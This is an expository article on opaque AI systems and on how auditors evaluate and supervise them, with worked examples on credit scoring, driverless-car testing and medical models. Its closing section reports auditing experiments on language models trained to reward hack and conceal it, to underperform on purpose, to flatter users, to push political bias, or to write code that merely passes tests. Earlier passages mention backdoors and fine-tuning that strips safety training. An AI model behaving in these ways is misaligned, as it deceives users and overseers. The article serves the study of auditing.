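# Opaque AI systems and the difficulty of auditing and supervising them in high-stakes use

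## What makes an AI system opaque, and to whom

Hospitals, welfare agencies, courts and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for judgments that people used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or when a car should brake. Some of these systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. Others use machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers in a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past examples. Somebody has to judge whether either kind of system does its job. An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot see or understand how it reaches its outputs. Such a system is commonly called a "black box".

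In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as "a property of the relation between a person and a system". He starts from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The same program can therefore be opaque to a nurse and clear to the engineer who wrote it, and it can become clear to the nurse after some training. Durán and Formanek later narrowed the definition to the steps of a justification, which the person can neither reach nor survey. Müller prefers that version because people who ask why a bank turned them down usually want reasons that could justify the refusal rather than a list of the machine's operations.

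### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguished three sources of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the gap in skill between people who write code and people who don't, and the scale at which machine-learning algorithms work. Burrell distinguished them because they call for different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by opening the files, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but the complexity that comes with scale can still leave a system opaque after both.

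Real systems combine these sources of opacity in different proportions. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because its maker keeps it proprietary. Drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that the program's documentation suggests the model itself is simple enough to follow. A large language model whose weights anyone may download is nearly the reverse. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused a particular output.

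Systems other than neural networks can also be complex. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hand-coded systems, "glass-box" systems, whose learned rules an expert can read, and black-box systems, whose learned rules even experts struggle to read. Its glass-box example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, so auditors can look up which variables raise the score. But the paper notes that a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for a person to follow, as can thousands of intersecting hand-written rules, so the difference between readable and opaque systems is one of degree.

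Müller classifies opacity by whom it affects and whether anyone could remove it. In *shallow* opacity, the users do not know the reasons for a decision, but the institution could find them out and share them. In *standard* opacity, the usual black-box problem, the experts and developers do not know the reasons either. *Deep* opacity is opacity that no expert could remove. Müller's examples of it concern data more than decisions. For instance, nobody can guarantee that a set of personal records is anonymous, because that depends on methods not yet invented and on other datasets that someone might combine with the records.

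In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. They add that frequent retraining can also cause opacity, since a developer who retrains a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### A loan score worked two ways

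Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 450:

score = 300 + 4 × (income in thousands of euros) + 10 × (years in current job) − 60 × (missed payments in the last two years)

An applicant earns 40,000 euros, has held the same job for three years and has missed one payment. The score is 300 + 160 + 30 − 60 = 430, and the lender refuses the loan.

If the lender says only that "the system" declined the application, the applicant faces secrecy, and Müller would call the opacity shallow. If the lender then publishes the program, the secrecy is gone, but an applicant who cannot read code is no better off. A friend who can read it can work out in a minute that the score would have been 490 without the missed payment, or exactly 450 with two more years in the job. Complexity does not add to the opacity here, because a missed payment lowers every applicant's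 score by the same 60 points.

Next, the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that takes 500 inputs, most of them drawn from bank transactions. The network passes them through two layers of 1,000 units each and ends in a single score. Leaving out constant terms, it has 500 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,501,000 weights. Written compactly, with x for the list of inputs, A and B for the two large tables of weights and c for the last thousand:

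score = c · f(B f(A x)), where f turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone

The function f makes the network opaque. Without it, the three sets of weights would multiply out into one list of 500 numbers, one per input, and the network would be a longer version of the old formula. Because of f, no single number in the file gives the effect of a missed payment, which depends on the other 499 inputs. A missed payment might lower one applicant's score by 80 points and another's by 5, and it might even raise a third applicant's score.

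The applicant can check about the same things whether the lender uses the formula or the network. They can find out whether the lender holds correct data and, if the lender will rerun the score with altered data, whether a clean payment record would have changed the result. The answer about the payment record holds for everybody if the lender uses the formula, but only for this applicant if it uses the network.

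A regulator that can demand documents can read the lender's whole policy from the formula and see that it has no term for sex or nationality. For the network, the same demand produces a million and a half numbers. The regulator can still run thousands of invented applicants through the network and compare the approval rates. But the lack of a "nationality" input doesn't show that the network ignores nationality, since some combination of the 500 other inputs may stand in for it.

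The formula's developer can explain all of it, including why a missed payment subtracts 60 points rather than 40. The network's developer can reproduce any score exactly and knows how the training went. But that developer may be unable to explain why this applicant failed, or to rule out strange scores for a kind of applicant nobody has tried, which is standard opacity. If a former customer asks whether someone could one day extract personal records from the network, the developer faces what Müller calls deep opacity.

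An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. Merely communicating the algorithm would not be enough, though telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. In Burrell's terms, the Court saw that ending secrecy does not give people the skill to understand an algorithm. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, an expert in the case had asked for much more: how the inputs become a score, the value the firm had assigned to the customer on each input, the ranges of raw information that would have produced the same values, and a list of other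 consumers whom the firm had scored by the same rules.

### Error, randomness and bias

Doboszewski and Elder argue that an opaque method is not necessarily a bad one. Their example comes from astronomy, where researchers consider using machine learning to turn sparse radio signals into images of black holes. Scientists trusted microscopes long before they fully understood them, because they could check the results in other ways. An opaque method can earn trust in the same way, by being right often enough under known conditions. But Doboszewski and Elder also require independent checks by other methods, which are hard to get outside science. For example, a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

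Errors also occur in systems with no learned model. Rystrøm and colleagues describe benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from distortions of policy built into the software.

Randomness is different from opacity. The loan network is opaque, but it returns the same score every time it receives the same application. A lottery for school places is random and easy to understand. Many language models choose words partly by chance, so a tester has to repeat each question, but a system can behave this way whether or not people can understand its mechanism.

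As an example of bias, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hand-written rule that denies a benefit to people with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read the rule, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave. They contrast it with a résumé-screening model that Amazon built and later scrapped, which had learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. A reader could find the problem with the benefits rule by thinking about it, but no single rule in Amazon's model contained the fault, so reviewers had to look for it in the model's behaviour.

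### Evaluation, audit and supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI developers, uses *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An *audit* is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, in order to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Running the loan network on 10,000 old loans and counting the defaults it failed to predict is an evaluation. An outside firm conducts an audit if it has agreed access and no stake in the result, and examines the lender's claim that nationality plays no part.

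*Supervision* means watching a system while it is in use, with the power to correct, override or stop it, as a loan officer does who sees each score before the letter goes out. Wood and Rebera distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve the system's action before it can go on, from a human "on the loop", who watches and may step in. They warn that neither position guarantees that the person can really intervene. The process may run too fast, as in high-frequency trading, or the person may not understand the system well enough or may have developed automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. In their main example, which is military, an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator who reviews the video can stop the process at that point, but nobody can intervene if the same system is inside a weapon that selects its own targets beyond radio range.

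### Degrees of access

How much an auditor can check depends on what the developer lets the auditor touch. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take their scale from software testing:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and observe outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
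- White-box access opens the model completely. The auditor can inspect its weights, its activations (the values its units take as it runs) and its gradients (how the output would shift if a number inside shifted slightly), and can train it further, which is known as fine-tuning.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's own test results.

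Casper and colleagues distinguish white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect and test the model itself, from outside-the-box access, which covers material such as documents and training data. Neither includes the other, so an auditor of the loan network could have every weight and never learn that the lender had left self-employed people out of the training records. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

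The labels are not standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues require at least de facto white-box access for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers the deployment (its logs, its prompts, and its records of what the system did with other software) but not the model's internals. It is safest to read "grey-box" broadly, as access to some internal signals or some parts of the deployment. Readers learn very little from the term unless the auditor specifies which.

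Access also tends to depend on a party's role. *AI Forensics* describes the typical pattern, in which the model's owner has white-box access, a business that runs somebody else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access unless the owner cooperates. The regulator in the loan example was better placed than this because it could demand the weights. A welfare agency that rents a general-purpose language model may itself be unable to see inside it. Even the owner can miss things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests. Whether black-box access can ever be enough for an audit is disputed.

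### Two meanings of data leakage

"Data leakage" refers to two unrelated faults. *Train–test leakage* occurs when information that would be missing in real use gets into a model's training or testing and makes the model look more accurate than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome to be predicted that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. For example, the lender's old records might include a field for "account sent to debt collectors", which staff fill in only after a customer has stopped paying. A model that learns from this field will predict past defaults very well but be of little use on new applicants, for whom the field is always empty.

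In *training-data exposure*, by contrast, a model gives out private or copyrighted material from its training data, as a bank's chatbot would if it answered a stranger's question with a customer's account details. A model can have this problem without having inflated accuracy figures, and vice versa.

The two faults are easy to confuse, partly because the same records help with both. Casper and colleagues say that access to datasets helps with checking privacy and copyright and with avoiding contaminated tests. They also use "leak" in another sense, for the escape of the model itself or of a company's trade secrets.

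### What a developer can disclose

Disclosure can mean handing over very different things. The table sets each against the sources of opacity it could reduce.

| What the developer discloses | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reduces it | No effect | No effect on a learned model, whose behaviour depends on its weights |
| Weights | Reduces it | No effect | No effect alone, though experts can then study the internals |
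| Training data | Reduces it | No effect | Slight: experts can trace some faults to their origin |
| Documentation | Reduces it | Reduces it if the developer writes for lay readers | Little effect |
| Internal test results | Reduces it | Reduces it if the results come in plain terms | No effect, but shows how well the system performs |
| Incident records | Reduces it | Reduces it somewhat | No effect, but shows where the system has failed |
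| Reasons for a single decision | Reduces it for that case | Reduces it | Reduces it for that case, if the reasons are the true ones |

The condition in the last row matters because the reasons given for a complex model's output usually come from a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterward and which may not match what the model computed. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, since its stated justifications tend not to be faithful to its actual reasoning, according to Casper and colleagues. A surer approach is to avoid the complexity by building an *interpretable model*, one simple enough to read directly, like the three-input formula, which an expert can fully understand once it is published.

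Test results and incident records don't explain how the system works, but on Doboszewski and Elder's view of trust they could be the most useful items in the table, because they help show whether the system is reliable.

Under *restricted disclosure*, a developer shows material in confidence to a named reviewer, regulator or court instead of publishing it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a firm must give information it claims is a trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Brundage and colleagues think public transparency alone is not enough for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

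Three claims about opacity each need separate evidence. The first is that opacity weakens audits, so that auditors who see less miss faults or reach wrong verdicts more often. The second is that opacity contributes to failures, including both kinds of data leakage and accidents in automated driving. Evidence for this claim must show that somebody missed a fault that a clearer view would have let them catch. Showing that a failed system was opaque is not enough, because many opaque systems work well. The third is that disclosing algorithms helps, which is true only if the people who receive the code, the data or the reasons find or correct something they would otherwise have missed.

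## What testing from the outside can and cannot prove

If an auditor with black-box access tests a system and finds no mistakes, how much that proves depends mostly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown chance that the system fails on any one trial. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

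(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

A hospital that checks 300 scans and finds no errors can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs to check 3,000 scans without finding an error.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Google's test fleet had driven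 about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone when the paper was published. By the same rule, that record was compatible with a death rate about 210 times that of human drivers.

A test without deaths is also the best case. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and harder questions need far more driving, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
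|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, testers would need 215 billion miles to show it. The human death rate used for comparison also changes during testing. It had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73.

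*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions, from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair when the data include only two or three deaths. But Kalra and Paddock derived the figure of 275 million miles without the Gaussian, and their 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

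The table shows that outside testing is more practical for injuries and ordinary crashes, which happen often enough for a large fleet to measure. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, now publishes comparisons of its crash and injury rates with those of human drivers. Testing from the outside works well when failures are common, but it is a poor way to measure rare failures, even severe ones.

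### Where the bound breaks

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match real use and the software stays the same. Each of these assumptions fails easily.

The loan network involves no randomness, so running 100 applications through it 30 times each counts as 100 trials, not 3,000, and the upper limit is 3% rather than 0.1%. Road miles can be similarly repetitive. A hundred cars that run identical software past the same junction every morning are mostly repeating one trial, and if low winter sun blinds one, it will probably blind the rest.

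A mismatch between test conditions and real use is a more serious problem. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles in dry weather without a death, but a tenth of its real driving will be in snow, where its death rate is 50 times that of human drivers. Its overall death rate will be at least five times the human rate, and the test would not reveal this. Test cars also usually carry a trained operator who takes over when a crash looks likely. To count these episodes properly, evaluators need the developer's logs to work out what the car would have done alone. A model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

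Strictly, each new version of the software resets the mile count to zero, because a different system drove the earlier miles. A developer who releases a new version every 10 million miles can therefore never show that any version's death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. Engineers may have good grounds for carrying over some of the old evidence, for example because an update changed only the dashboard display, but an outside tester doesn't know what changed and so can't rely on those grounds.

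The derivation doesn't depend on opacity, so a simple system that nobody has read needs as many trials as an opaque one. But people can also learn how a simple system behaves by reading it. Anyone who reads the lender's three-input formula can see, without running trials, that it takes 60 points off any applicant's score for a missed payment.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/n bound avoids this problem by assuming that testers draw their trials at random from real use. Even then, it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate and doesn't rule out failures altogether. This matters when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker who finds a single input that defeats it can send that input every time.

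### Models with equal scores

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random portion of their data kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why a good score on such data may not carry over to real use. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The test does not favour any of these models, so the one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training.

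Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, not a neural network. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so more testing on early case counts would never distinguish them. Yet by the model's equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

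D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in large models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

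The medical case is smaller but closer to real use. The team trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start, and tested them on a type of camera not used for any of the training images. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for their diagnoses on all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of those probabilities differed on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have chosen between them from their test scores. A test of ten copies on one new camera can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that the problem occurs in a model designed for real clinics.

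The same fault occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues found it in a model as simple as the lender's formula, a genetic score for pressure inside the eye. They built 1,000 versions of the score. The versions were weighted sums that used different choices from sets of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All performed about equally well on British participants, but a version's performance on them was only weakly related to its performance on participants from other backgrounds (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Anyone could read the formulas, but reading them would not have revealed which versions would perform well on those other participants.

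D'Amour and colleagues revealed the problem by testing from the outside. They ran *stress tests*, which feed a model inputs that differ from its training data in a chosen way and require no view of its internals. But they needed to know which cameras and populations the training data had covered. An auditor who has only the finished model would have to guess at this outside-the-box information.

### The asthma rule

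Sometimes the data are unsuited to the task, and every well-trained model learns the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification and cite a medical case described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from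 pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that treatment.

Testing on held-out data could not have exposed the model's error of rating asthma as protective. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model with this error predicted deaths more accurately than one that rated asthma as a danger. More data from the same hospitals would only have made the false rule look more certain.

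The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received faster treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma rule, but its users could correct it by changing one number.

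Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients. It adds up values read from one graph for each of 46 patient features and from a few heat maps for pairs of features. The asthma rule appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the team suspected the same cause.

This is the best-known argument for readable models, but it is weaker evidence against black-box testing than people often think. An auditor who couldn't see inside the neural network could have submitted the same invented patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The auditor would have needed to think of trying asthma, which the readable rules suggested, and to know enough medicine to see that the answer was wrong. An auditor could test all 46 features one at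 a time, but they form 1,035 pairs, and a neural network can also respond to combinations of three or more. Past a certain point there are too many combinations to check, and the fear about pregnant women was that such checks would miss an error.

Reading a model doesn't show whether it is right either, because that depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the unrepaired pneumonia model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide on that care.

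### Five objections to black-box audits, and an auditor's reply

Casper and colleagues give five arguments that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms using black-box methods, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe.

Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't contain. One example is a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people. For a credit score or a benefits system with years of decisions behind it, this is a good answer, and arguably better than any set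 of invented cases. But a system that hasn't been used yet has no history to examine, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no trace in the records.

The next objection is that an auditor with black-box access can't tell the parts of a system apart. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter caught the request. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw, because she thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out where. Her example is an Optum health-care algorithm that treated black patients badly. Her argument holds for harm that has already happened but is less convincing for harm that might happen. A chatbot that depends entirely on its filter becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets around the filter, and an auditor who can't see the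 filter can't warn of that risk.

Casper and colleagues also say that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing anything else. O'Neil doesn't mind what the reasoning looks like "as long as it *consistently* passes the discrimination tests", and she would run many of them. But the retina models show that passing several tests doesn't guarantee consistency, since a model can pass on four cameras and behave differently on the fifth. O'Neil's reply also doesn't address developers who game the tests. Her method gives some protection against this, because a company can't change decisions it has already made about real people, though it may be able to choose which records it hands over.

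The two sides nearly agree about explanations. Casper and colleagues say that methods that explain a decision by altering the inputs often fail to find its real cause, and that a dishonest developer can manipulate them to make a harmful decision look harmless. O'Neil thinks that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should measure harm instead. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone refused a phone contract in Austria has a legal right to understand the decision, and statistics about how the company treats its customers in general don't explain it.

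Casper and colleagues' last objection is that black-box findings don't help anyone repair the system. The main remedy such findings allow is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may hide the fault without removing it. As evidence, they cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. O'Neil answers that repair is an engineer's job, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She is right about the conflict, but checking afterward whether the repair worked is surely still an auditor's job.

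O'Neil says all five points are wrong, but she accepts the facts behind three of them and denies only that they matter. Most of the dispute is about what an audit is for. A system's record of decisions is the evidence for whether it has treated groups of people unequally while in use, and the model's weights add little. But that record provides almost no evidence about whether the system could do something terrible that it hasn't done yet.

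Access to a model's internals might help with that question, and Casper and colleagues give an example. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Without internal access, the auditor can only run conversations and look for flattery, and finding none in a hundred conversations doesn't rule it out in the next. An auditor with internal access can check whether the model's activations differ between users who call themselves liberal and users who call themselves conservative. If the difference isn't represented anywhere in the model, the model can't act on it. This would be much stronger evidence than any number of conversations without flattery, if the auditor could be sure of having looked in the right way. But Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open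 problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a position between the two, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Documents describe what a developer meant to build, while an auditor's queries can produce evidence about the actual system before anyone is harmed. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. As with the 3/n bound, that guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the version people use, with the kinds of input they send.

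### Failures that nobody counts

The arithmetic so far depends on testers noticing every failure. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, explains why they often can't. Lawyers in New York who use AI to draft court papers must review the drafts carefully. Review can catch errors of commission, such as an invented case, because the reviewer can look the case up. But if the draft omits a binding precedent, nothing in it points to the omission, so the reviewer can find it only by doing the legal research again.

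A failure rate measured by reviewing outputs is therefore a lower bound on the real rate, p. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of the failures, they see failures at a rate of p × d. A clean run of n trials limits that product to 3/n, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is 3/(n × d). With 3,000 clean drafts and reviewers who catch half of all errors, the limit is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If they catch one error in twenty, it is 2%. Nobody knows what d is for legal AI because, according to Williams, the existing studies measure how often the tools fail but not how likely a user is to notice.

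Testers who deliberately attack a system will find only some of the ways to break it, so the failures they find are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. The number of failures may greatly exaggerate how often ordinary users will run into trouble. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, therefore separates the severity of a fault, which black-box tests of a general-purpose model can estimate, from the risk it poses in a particular product. That risk depends on who uses the product and for what, so estimating it takes some grey-box knowledge of the deployment, such as the institution's rules and the kinds of people it serves. Pinacho-Davidson also treats a dangerous answer to an ordinary question as worse than one that took an elaborate trick to obtain.

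### Whether a model must be understood to be trusted

One response to the limits of testing is to stop using models that people can't understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields. She objects to relying on post-hoc explanations instead. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation in its place. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the reader can't tell which.

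Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate than a black box, although greater accuracy is the usual defence of black boxes. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure or previous arrests, she says, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Underspecification further supports Rudin's position, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple enough to read.

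The pneumonia study offers some support. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best black box tied at 0.783. The comparison did not include new neural networks, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients, which would put them roughly level with the readable model. On the project's other set of patients, though, logistic regression scored 0.09 lower than the networks. The readable methods of the time did lose accuracy, but better ones seem to have removed most of that loss, at least for tables of patient data. Rudin also proposes interpretable models for images, but the pneumonia study doesn't show whether one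 could replace a network that analyzes retinal images.

Some philosophers think Rudin, a computer scientist, asks for the wrong thing. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone understands it. The position is called *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had worked it out for computer simulations and named four sources of evidence for reliability:

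- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of the method's successes and failures
- expert knowledge

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the list to the methods and research cultures that produce an algorithm, all of them external to the algorithm. This standard is more demanding than a good test score. The retina models would fail on robustness as soon as someone tested them with the fifth camera. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Durán and Jongsma want doctors to keep assessing even a reliable system's recommendations. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons for acting on such a system's output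 as *defeasible*, meaning that further evidence can overturn them.

The pneumonia networks are a hard case for this view. They had passed validation on held-out patients. Expert knowledge exposed the asthma rule, as a reliabilist would hope, but only because the experts could see the rule in a different, readable model. A reliabilist can correctly answer that the networks were reliable at predicting deaths under normal care, and that nobody had shown them to be reliable at deciding who should receive that care. But somebody still has to notice that these are different tasks, and from outside they look the same because the inputs and outputs are identical.

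London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends opaque systems by appealing to the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and did the same with lithium for mood disorders. Because medical theories about causes are often incomplete or mistaken, London prefers a treatment that demonstrably works to one with a satisfying explanation. By that standard, a diagnostic system must be carefully shown to be accurate at its specific task, and explaining its reasoning matters less.

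The comparison with drugs is a good one, but testing a model this way could put patients at risk. Researchers establish that a drug works by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. The equivalent for the pneumonia model would be a trial in which its scores helped decide who went home. The 1990s project was planning such a trial but excluded the neural networks because nobody could tell which patients they would endanger.

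## Experiments that give auditors different degrees of access

An auditor who misses a fault in a working system may never find out, so ordinary audits can't show how much difference more access would have made. Some researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to auditors who don't know what the misbehaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which four human teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the job, and to conceal this. Three of the teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of access to the model's weights from the value of access to its training data, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*,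 Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### AuditBench

To run more audits, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, for the agent to audit. Each copy plays a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model leans toward Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

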